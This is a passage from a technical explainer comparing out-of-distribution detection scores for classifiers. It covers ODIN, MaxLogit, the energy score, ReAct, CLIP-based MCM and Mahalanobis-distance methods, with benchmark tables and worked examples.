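The learned quantities need not match the probabilities in the formula. Hsu and colleagues say that there is no principled way to learn those probabilities without OOD examples, and they rely on the structure to encourage the right behaviour. This can fail, as when the numerator was an ordinary weighted sum and a DenseNet ranked Gaussian noise above CIFAR-100 images so consistently that its AUROC was 7%. The method also requires training a new classifier, whereas ODIN can be applied to one that is already trained. With the cosine version, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.9%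 on CIFAR-100 and hardly changed on CIFAR-10.

Hsu and colleagues set the step size by trying six values and keeping the one that most increased the average score of held-out ID images. They reasoned that a large increase for ID images should be enough to separate them from OOD images. The procedure needs no labels and yields one step size for all OOD datasets. It still depends on ODIN's original observation that ID scores rise more than OOD scores, because it doesn't measure how much OOD scores rise.

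Hsu and colleagues also ran the original ODIN without OOD data, using a temperature of 1,000 and their own rule for the step. They reported the share of OOD images rejected when a detector accepts 95% of ID images. The table lists the FPR95 for DenseNets, which is 100% minus their figures.

| Training data and OOD images | MSP | ODIN tuned on OOD data | ODIN without OOD data | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
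| CIFAR-10; TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10; SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100; LSUN, shrunk | 76.3% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 6.2% |
| CIFAR-100; SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost most of its advantage over the MSP without OOD images to tune on. The comparison may exaggerate this loss because the figures for tuned ODIN come from an earlier paper, which used separately trained DenseNets. The untuned version did better in the third row, which suggests that the networks differed in ways that affected the results. The loss may also be exaggerated because the smallest step that Hsu and colleagues tried was 0.0025, while 0.0014 usually worked best for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet in 2017. Generalized ODIN had the lowest FPR95 in all four rows without using any OOD images.

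### New styles and new classes

Hsu and colleagues then tested what kind of change these methods detect. They used DomainNet, which contains the same 345 classes as photographs, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and tested the methods on sketches of those classes, which have a new style, and on photographs of the remaining classes, which show new objects.

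For quick drawings of the known classes, the AUROC was 78.8% with the MSP, 96.4% with ODIN and 96.9% with Generalized ODIN. For sketches of the known classes, it rose from 75.5% with the MSP to 80.7% with ODIN and 84.5% with Generalized ODIN. For photographs of new classes, it fell from 75.1% to 69.9% and 69.8%, respectively. Both methods were therefore better than the MSP at detecting covariate shift, which a good classifier might be expected to handle, but worse at detecting semantic shift. Most of the original tests changed the classes and the source of the images together, so they could not have shown this difference.

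A similar pattern appears in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who tuned ODIN on OOD images from classes absent from the test. They left out the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images used in the 2017 experiments because visible artefacts made them too easy to detect. The table gives the AUROC for near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| Training data | Images | MSP | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
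| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 88.0% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 91.7% | 92.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Near-OOD | 76.0% | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Far-OOD | 85.2% | 89.5% | 85.5% |

On ImageNet, ODIN was better than the MSP at detecting far-OOD images and worse at detecting near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-10, where its early results had made it well known, it was worse at both. ODIN also did worse than the MSP in the experiments with LogitGap, which used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and the same six OOD datasets. Its average FPR95 was 63.8%, compared with 37.2% for the MSP and 34.9% for LogitGap.

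Zhang and colleagues also tested a temperature chosen only to calibrate the classifier, with no pixel step. It matched or slightly exceeded the MSP everywhere, scoring 88.1% on near-OOD and 91.0% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and 77.1% and 87.6% for the full ImageNet. Much of the harm on near-OOD images therefore comes from ODIN's more extreme settings. A milder temperature avoids that harm and keeps part of the gain on far-OOD images.

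## Which output scores came after ODIN?

At a high temperature, ODIN's ranking barely depends on the softmax, and from 2019 researchers began to compute detection scores from the logits directly.

### The largest logit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the largest logit as a detection score and called it MaxLogit:

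$$s_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x).$$

They wanted a score for networks with many classes. CIFAR-10's classes are fairly distinct, but many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes look alike, and a network may divide its probability among several of them. The MSP is then low even though the object is familiar. Image A from the ODIN example, with logits of 6, 5 and −5, shows this on a small scale. Image B, with logits of 3, 0 and 0, has a higher MSP (90.9% versus 73.1%), but image A's largest logit is twice as high.

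For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replacing the MSP with MaxLogit raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% for textures, from 79% to 83% for Places365 scenes and from 75% to 77% for LSUN scenes. For a network trained on Places365, the average AUROC over five OOD datasets rose from 76.0% to 85.8%. More than half of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, while the AUROC for photographs of new kinds of scene rose only from 61% to 64%. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC barely changed, from 90.08% to 90.22%.

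MaxLogit also works when an image can have several correct labels, such as "person" and "bicycle". A softmax divides probability between these labels, so a picture with two familiar objects gets a lower MSP. On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several labels each, MaxLogit reached an AUROC of 90.3%, and applying a softmax to the logits lowered this by 19.6%.

A large logit is not always a sign of a good match. *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) writes the logit of class k, for features h and class weights $w_k$, as

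$$f_k = \lVert w_k \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert \cos(w_k, h) + b_k.$$

A class's logit can be high because the features point in that class's direction or because they are large. The paper's score uses only the angle between the features and that direction. ViM, another later detector, combines logits with information from the features.

### The energy score

MaxLogit ignores every logit but one. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all of them:

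$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The name comes from energy-based models, which assign each input an energy, a number that is lower for inputs like the training data. The score above is the negative of this energy.

The log-sum is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log C, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. It is 6.31 for image A and 3.09 for image B. Like MaxLogit, it reverses the MSP's ranking of the two images. Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the three scores are related:

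$$\log s_{\text{MSP}} = \log \frac{e^{f_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}} = s_{\text{MaxLogit}} - s_{\text{energy}}.$$

For image A this is 6 − 6.31 = −0.31, the logarithm of 73.1%. The subtraction cancels the overall level of the logits, so the MSP depends only on the differences between them. For example, adding 7 to each of image B's logits gives 10, 7 and 7. The MSP is still 90.9%, but the energy score rises from 3.09 to 10.09.

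The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, is useful if familiar images tend to have higher logits than unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 picture with an SVHN house number. The two images' top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The table gives averages over six OOD datasets for Wide ResNets.

| Training data | Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
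|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 80.4% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 73.6% | 79.6% |

The energy score did slightly better than ODIN without any settings to tune. Its advantage over the MSP varied by dataset. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the FPR95 from 30.8% to 8.3% for cropped LSUN scenes, but only from 59.3% to 52.8% for textures, where the AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. The six test datasets did not include CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, the usual near-OOD tests for CIFAR-10.

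Liu and colleagues also tried adding a temperature to the score, making it $T \log \sum_j e^{f_j/T}$, and found that large values of $T$ made detection worse. The approximation used for ODIN explains why, since it shows that the score approaches $T \log C + \bar f$ as $T$ grows. The score then ranks images by their mean logit and loses the information in the largest one.

### Does the energy score measure density?

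Liu and colleagues also had a theoretical reason for preferring the energy score, which they describe as aligned with p(x), the probability density of the inputs. The idea comes from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), which reinterprets the logits as a joint density of images and labels:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y} p(x,y) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{energy}}(x)}}{Z}.$$

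Z is the same for every image, so under this interpretation the energy score ranks images exactly as their density does. *ETran* (2023) uses the same assumption to criticise the MSP. Substituting p(x) into the identity gives

$$\log s_{\text{MSP}} = -\log p(x) + f_{\max} - \log Z,$$

in which a higher density lowers the MSP unless the largest logit rises enough to compensate.

Ordinary training does not ensure that the energy score reflects the density of the images. Adding any number c(x) that depends on the image to all of that image's logits multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the predictions and the training loss stay the same, but the energy score rises by c(x). Two classifiers can therefore assign the same class probabilities to every image and still rank the images in opposite orders by energy. At least one of those rankings must differ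 from the ranking by density.

*Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) calls this an extra degree of freedom in the softmax. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) states as a theorem that, as a result, the energy score need not reflect the density. The 2019 paper had already pointed out this freedom, and its method uses it by training the network so that the log-sum does model the images.

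A real network can make such a shift, because adding the same vector v to the weights of every class adds v·h(x) to every logit. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours one choice of v, but for reasons unrelated to how common an image is.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the energy score of the training images. The loss for an image of class y is the log-sum minus $f_y$, and reducing it raises $f_y$ and lowers the other logits. If image B belongs to the first class, a small training step changes its logits in the proportions +0.091, −0.045 and −0.045. The energy score rises because the first logit contributes most to the log-sum. The same happens for any image whose correct class already has more than half the probability.

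This helps explain why familiar images often score high, but it doesn't make the score a density estimate. The loss includes no unfamiliar images, and training may raise their scores too because the network uses the same weights for every image.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that density is not why the energy score works. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the OOD data, an ordinary classifier's energy score had an AUROC of 91%. The 2019 model, whose log-sum had been trained to represent density, reached only 67% with that density as the score, although its softmax score reached 89%. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the three figures were 87%, 67% and 87%. The networks differed in other ways, but better modelling of density did not guarantee better detection.

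### Capping unusually large features

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the penultimate-layer features to find the cause of overconfidence. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average values were similar across features for familiar images but much more uneven for unfamiliar ones, with sharp peaks in a few features. These peaks can raise the logits.

ReAct caps every feature at a value c before the last layer computes the logits:

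$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad f = W \bar h + b.$$

Suppose each of three features has a weight of 1 for a class. A familiar image with features of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 gets a logit of 2.9, and an unfamiliar one with features of 0.1, 0.2 and 4.0 gets 4.3. Capping each feature at c = 1 changes the logits to 2.7 and 1.3, so the familiar image now scores higher.

Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of the features of ID images fall below it. They chose this percentile from seven candidates, using Gaussian noise as the only OOD data. The table gives the average FPR95 without and with the cap.

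| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.7% → 53.8% | 80.7% → 75.5% | 67.0% → 58.3% |
| ODIN | 31.1% → 28.8% | 66.2% → 59.9% | 56.5% → 44.1% |
| Energy | 35.6% → 32.9% | 71.9% → 59.6% | 58.4% → 31.4% |

The cap improved detection with every score, and the gain was largest for the energy score on ImageNet. That gain varied with the OOD images. The FPR95 fell from 55.7% to 20.4% for the plants and animals of iNaturalist, but only from 53.7% to 47.3% for textures. A cap at the 65th percentile was worse than no cap, with an average FPR95 of 74.6%, because it also removed much of the information in familiar images. At the 90th percentile, classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. A user can avoid this loss by classifying accepted images with the uncapped features.

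Later methods alter the features or logits in other ways. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) removes a large share of an image's activations and slightly adjusts the rest before computing the energy score. In *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) rescale the logits instead. Unlike ReAct, which needs ID images to set its cap, their method needs no training data.

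Changing how the classifier learns can improve these scores further. Lu and colleagues describe LogitNorm as a method that holds the length of the logit vector constant during training to reduce overconfidence. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that an extended version improves several post-hoc detectors, including the MSP and ReAct, on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Post-hoc scores are still weakest on near-OOD images. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites large benchmarks in which such methods, including energy and activation shaping, stop improving when the unfamiliar classes resemble the known ones.

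### From class weights to class names

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, applied the maximum-softmax idea to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. The detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the names of the K known classes:

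1. Encode a sentence such as "this is a photo of a dog" for each class.
2. Encode the test image and compute its cosine similarity $s_i$ to each sentence.
3. Apply a softmax to the similarities and take the largest value as the detection score:

$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/T}}.$$

"In-distribution" here means belonging to a listed class. A wolf is OOD for a list that contains only dogs, even if CLIP's training data included wolves.

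The next table shows results with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list, averaged over four OOD datasets. The first two scores add a linear layer on top of CLIP's image features and train it on ImageNet. The last two use no ImageNet training images.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, trained layer | 59.9% | 82.0% |
| Energy, trained layer | 35.9% | 92.3% |
| Largest cosine similarity, no softmax | 69.1% | 83.6% |
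| MCM | 42.7% | 90.8% |

The softmax score did much worse than the energy score with the trained layer, but adding a softmax helped greatly with the cosine similarities. Ming and colleagues found that an unfamiliar image has a similar cosine with every class name, while a familiar image's best match stands out from the average. They describe the softmax as magnifying this difference.

The softmax seems mostly to subtract the average cosine from the highest one. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, and in a test with 100 ImageNet classes the detection threshold on the best match was only about 0.26. With differences this small, a softmax with T = 1 is already in the large-temperature range used in ODIN, where the score depends on the gap between the highest value and the mean. Raising T to 10 in the same test made little difference, which is consistent with this explanation. If a picture is somewhat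 similar to every sentence, subtracting the average removes that shared similarity.

MCM also did well on some near-OOD images, where the known and OOD classes are similar, such as dogs and wolves. With ten ImageNet classes as known and 20 as OOD, its FPR95 was 5.0%, compared with 9.4% for the MSP on a fine-tuned CLIP. With the two sets swapped, MCM's FPR95 was 12.9% and the MSP's was 12.5%.

### When energy loses to the softmax

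The level of the logits can also mislead a detector when a network learns its classes in stages. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The network learned the species in 5, 10 or 20 groups and kept no images from earlier groups. The OOD images showed species from the next group to be learned. The table gives FPR95, with AUROC in brackets, for a network with an ordinary linear last layer. The paper's definition of FPR95 does not specify which class is positive.

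| Score | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.2% (79.3%) | 71.9% (77.4%) | 67.9% (79.6%) |
| MaxLogit | 59.4% (84.2%) | 66.4% (80.9%) | 70.7% (78.1%) |
| Energy | 59.7% (83.8%) | 66.1% (79.9%) | 76.9% (73.4%) |

The energy score did better than the MSP with 5 groups and worse with 20, probably because training in stages leaves the classes with logits at different levels. Suppose a species from an early group gives logits of 5, 0 and 0, and an unknown bird gives 8, 7 and 6 because it resembles several recently learned species. Their energy scores are 5.01 and 8.41, which wrongly rank the unknown bird as more familiar. The MSP is unaffected by the difference in level and ranks them correctly, with 98.7% for the known species and 66.5% for the unknown bird.

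The identity may also explain why energy did worse than MaxLogit with 20 groups. The energy score equals the largest logit minus the log of the MSP, so for a given largest logit it is higher when the network divides its probability among several species. An unknown bird that resembles many known ones therefore gets a higher score, which makes it harder to detect as unknown.

Other work supports the premise that staged training biases the outputs. *OpenCIL* (2024), a benchmark of 60 combinations of learning method and detector, found that networks trained in stages can be severely biased towards newly added classes and OOD images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) reports that this bias and an accompanying loss of confidence get worse with more stages.

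The explanation is still an inference, because comparing the scores does not isolate the level of the logits. Unequal class weights are probably not the whole cause. A method designed to correct for them and restore lost confidence had an FPR95 of 74.3% with 20 groups, worse than the plain MSP's 67.9%.

Changing the last layer provides stronger evidence. Udayangani and colleagues replaced it with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, whose learned functions each respond mainly to a limited range of feature values, so learning new classes disturbs the old ones less. With 20 groups of birds, energy's disadvantage in FPR95 shrank from 9.0 to 3.8 percentage points. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sketches and other renderings of ImageNet classes, energy trailed the MSP by 13.2 points with 20 groups and a linear layer, but led by 1.5 points with the new layer.

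## Can distance in feature space reveal unfamiliar inputs?

MaxLogit, the energy score and ODIN all start from the logits. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the features from the step before the logits. They measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. OpenMax had already used distances from class means, but in logit space. The new detector also accounted for how much the features normally vary in each direction, using the Mahalanobis distance, a statistic from 1936.

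### Distance in units of spread

Suppose a network has two features that, within a class, both have a mean of 0 and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the class mean in ordinary distance, but a deviation of 2 is normal for the first feature and very rare for the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each squared deviation by that feature's variance, which gives 2²/2² = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.5² = 16 for the second.

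Real features are also correlated, so the general formula uses a covariance matrix Σ, which records how every pair of features varies together. For an image with features h and a class c with mean $\mu_c$, the squared distance is

$$d_c^2 = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c),$$

and the detection score is the negative of the smallest one:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c d_c^2.$$

The class means are averages over the training images. To get Σ, Lee and colleagues subtracted the class mean from each training image's features and computed one covariance matrix from all the results. This assumes that every class has the same shape and differs only in position. Sharing the matrix also avoids a practical problem on CIFAR-100, where a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse. Each class has only 500 training images, too few to vary in all 512 dimensions of their ResNet's features.

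### From Gaussian classes to a softmax classifier

Lee and colleagues justified the method with a link between the softmax and Gaussian distributions, or bell curves in many dimensions. Assume that the features of each class c follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance Σ, and that a share $\beta_c$ of all images belongs to that class. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every class, the log of the joint density of h and c is

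$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \log\beta_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability of class c by exponentiating this expression and dividing by the sum over all classes. The term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels. What remains is a softmax over the logits

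$$f_c = w_c^\top h + b_c, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c.$$

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to the same kind of last layer that a neural network has. The cancelled term also makes the distance useful for detection. For example, suppose a single feature h has a variance of 1 within each of two equally common classes, whose means are −1 and 1. The softmax probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-2h})$, which is 99.9999998% at h = 10. But the squared distance from the nearer mean is 81, so the input is extremely unusual under the same Gaussian model that gives it a near-certain label.

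A softmax classifier can also be correct when the classes are not Gaussian. Suppose instead that the feature is spread evenly between −3 and 3, and that an input with feature h belongs to the second class with probability $1/(1+e^{-2h})$. The same softmax classifier is still exactly right, although neither class has a Gaussian distribution. More generally, multiplying all the class densities by the same positive function of h, and rescaling, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A trained softmax layer therefore provides no evidence that the features are Gaussian, just as it does not determine the overall level of the logits.

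Lee and colleagues wrote only that the features "might also follow" such a distribution, and supported the idea with experiments on a 34-layer ResNet. Assigning each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. A two-dimensional plot of the CIFAR-10 features showed ten separate clusters. With TinyImageNet as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance also detected more OOD images than the ordinary distance or the MSP.

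The accuracy result supports the Gaussian assumption less than it seems to. Choosing the nearest class depends only on differences between distances, so the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels again, and many non-Gaussian distributions would give the same result. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied a standard test of normality to a network's features, and the test rejected normality for the classes at the 5% significance level. When classes are large, even a slight departure from a Gaussian can lead to rejection, so this result alone doesn't show how much the departure matters for detection.

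### The perturbation and the other layers

The complete detector adds two steps to the distance. One is a small input perturbation like ODIN's, except that it moves each pixel value in the direction that brings the image closer to its nearest class. The other is to use several layers of the network instead of only the last hidden one:

1. At the end of each block of layers, average every channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel.
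2. Using the training images, compute the class means and the shared covariance for each of these layers.
3. For a new image and each layer ℓ, find the nearest class, perturb the image by a small step ε to reduce that distance, and compute the score $M_\ell$ of the perturbed image.
4. Add up the scores with a weight for each layer: $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

A small logistic regression, a two-class classifier, learns the weights from ID and OOD images. Early layers respond to simple properties such as colour and texture. For LSUN and TinyImageNet, they often gave better scores than the final features.

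The table shows how much each step contributed for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD data. It gives the share of OOD images detected (100% minus the FPR95).

| Score | OOD images caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Distance with perturbation | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| Distance with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
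| Distance with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The distance alone detected many more house numbers than the MSP but far fewer than ODIN. Adding either of the extra steps was enough to detect more than ODIN. However, Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both steps using images from SVHN itself.

They also tested the detector on adversarial examples. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it detected images from one strong attack with an AUROC of 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier method. It still reached 93.9% when its weights were fitted using a much simpler attack. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it.

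### Tuning on OOD images and on adversarial ones

For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to choose the step size and train a weight for every layer. These weights let the detector adapt more closely than ODIN to one kind of OOD image.

Because users may have no OOD images to tune on, the team repeated the experiments with adversarial examples instead, which they made from ID images using a fast one-step attack. The table shows the share of OOD images that ResNets detected under each kind of tuning.

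| Training data; OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10; SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10; LSUN | 45.4% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100; SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100; TinyImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
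| CIFAR-100; LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

When tuned without OOD images, the Mahalanobis detector lost more than half of its detections for CIFAR-100 against SVHN, and ODIN fell below the MSP. Lee and colleagues nevertheless wrote that their method keeps its performance without OOD images and even outperforms ODIN tuned with them. The claim about ODIN holds for 15 of their 18 combinations of network and datasets. The three exceptions all use SVHN's images of house numbers as the OOD data.

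A detector tuned on one OOD dataset can also fail on another. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the detector for a CIFAR-100 ResNet on SVHN and then tested it on LSUN scenes. The AUROC was 43.4%, worse than chance, compared with 98.2% after tuning on LSUN. Tuning on LSUN and testing on SVHN worked much better, with an AUROC of 92.5%.

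### What the distance measures

Kamoi and Kobayashi wanted to explain why the method worked, because they considered its assumption that all classes share a covariance implausible. The last layer of a classifier compares features with class weights mostly by direction, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction, which gives the classes different covariances. A plot of the features in a small MNIST network with only two features showed that the shared covariance described the classes badly.

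Their explanation uses principal components, the perpendicular directions in which data vary most, second most and so on. If $y_i$ is an image's deviation from the mean along component i, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it, then

$$d^2 = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Dividing by a small variance makes a small deviation count heavily, as it did for the point (0, 2). Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore split the 512 components of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's features into the first nine and the rest. They measured how well each group classified CIFAR-10 images and how well it detected SVHN images.

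| Components used | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| First 9 | 94.1% | 88.1% |
| Other 503 | 20.5% | 94.1% |

The directions most useful for classification were worse for detection than the remaining 503. Those 503 were almost useless for telling classes apart, but they detected SVHN's images of house numbers as well as the full set did. For comparison, the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 89.3%. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learns to keep some combinations of features nearly constant across its training images, and SVHN images shift those values.

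Class labels didn't matter much either. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to the features of all the training images and measured each input's distance from the overall mean. This also gave an AUROC of 93.9%. They concluded that the detector uses information that has little to do with confidence in a class, which differs from the explanation Lee and colleagues gave.

If so, the distance and ODIN should make different mistakes, and combining them should help. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet tuned on SVHN and tested on LSUN, adding ODIN's score as another input to the logistic regression raised the AUROC from 86.1% to 98.4%, but on CIFAR-100 it only raised it from 43.4% to 51.9%.

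### Gram matrices: detection without OOD examples

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, kept the idea of looking at many layers but removed the need for OOD images. A convolutional layer produces several channels, each of which is a small map of where in the image some pattern occurs. If F is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix is

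$$G = F F^\top.$$

A Gram matrix's entry for channels i and j is large when both are active at the same positions. Gram matrices are commonly used to describe an image's texture and style. Sastry and Oore also raised every activation to a power p, up to 10, before multiplying, and took the p-th root of the result. Higher powers emphasise the strongest activations, and using them improved detection.

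For each class, they recorded the smallest and largest value of every entry over the training images that the network assigned to that class. A new image gets a penalty whenever one of its entries falls outside the range for its predicted class. If the range is 2 to 10, a value of 12 exceeds the maximum by a fifth and adds 0.2, a value of 1 adds 0.5, and a value of 7 adds nothing. The detector adds up the penalties in each layer, divides each total by that layer's average for held-out ID images so that no layer dominates, and sums the results. A picture that the network labels "dog" therefore gets a high score if its intermediate features are unlike those of the training images labelled "dog".

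On the ResNets that Lee and colleagues had released, Sastry and Oore's method caught 97.6% of SVHN images when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 80.8% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector caught 91.9% when tuned on SVHN, but only 41.9% when tuned on adversarial examples. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that their method does poorly on near-OOD images, whose textures and style are ordinary. This fits with their finding that early layers were much more informative than late ones.

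### Subtracting what all images share

The Mahalanobis distance has the same weakness. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The OOD images were unusually far from the class means in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but no farther than familiar images in the remaining directions. Because the distance adds up all the directions, the many uninformative ones obscured the difference in the other 120.

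Variation in uninformative directions can hide a deviation in an informative one. Suppose a familiar image's squared deviation, divided by the variance, averages 1 in each of 500 uninformative directions. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the sum averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32 across images. An unfamiliar image that adds 25 in one informative direction is then hard to notice, because 25 is less than one standard deviation.

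Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single background Gaussian, fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

$$d_{\text{rel},c}^2 = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0).$$

In a direction where every class has the same mean, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so their contributions cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the background variance is larger because it includes the gaps between the class means, so most of the distance remains for an image that falls in such a gap. The method has no settings to tune.

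| Training data; OOD data | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100; CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Genetic sequences of known bacteria; of new bacteria | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |

These figures are AUROCs. The correction improves the distance, but on the two image tests the result is barely better than the MSP. In the genetics test, the plain distance got worse as the classifier got better. Its AUROC fell from 66.2% early in training to 53.1% at the end, while the relative distance's AUROC rose and then levelled off.

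The background term is the same single-Gaussian distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi found to detect house numbers as well as the full method, yet Ren and colleagues improved detection by subtracting it. Both results can be right because the OOD images differ. House numbers come from a different kind of photograph and differ from CIFAR images in features that all CIFAR images share. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have those features in common, so the background distance is mostly noise when telling the two datasets apart. The relative distance may therefore detect near-OOD images better but far-OOD images somewhat worse.

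Another fix keeps the plain distance but adjusts its covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised average AUROC on four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Features from language models

Feature distances can be computed from just a list of numbers for each input, so the method is easy to apply to text. Ren and colleagues used CLINC, a set of requests sorted by what the user wants, and tried to detect requests that fell outside the known categories. They took their features from BERT, a language model trained on general text. The table shows the AUROC before and after they fine-tuned BERT to classify the known requests.

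| BERT features | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | not available | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 97.0% | 97.9% | 97.6% |

A general language model records much about a sentence that is irrelevant to the request, and subtracting the background removes it. Fine-tuning seems to have the same effect, since it left the two distances almost equal. Ren and colleagues saw something similar with a large image network. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance detected CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 93.1% for the relative distance. On fine-tuned models, then, the choice of score mattered much less than the quality of the features.

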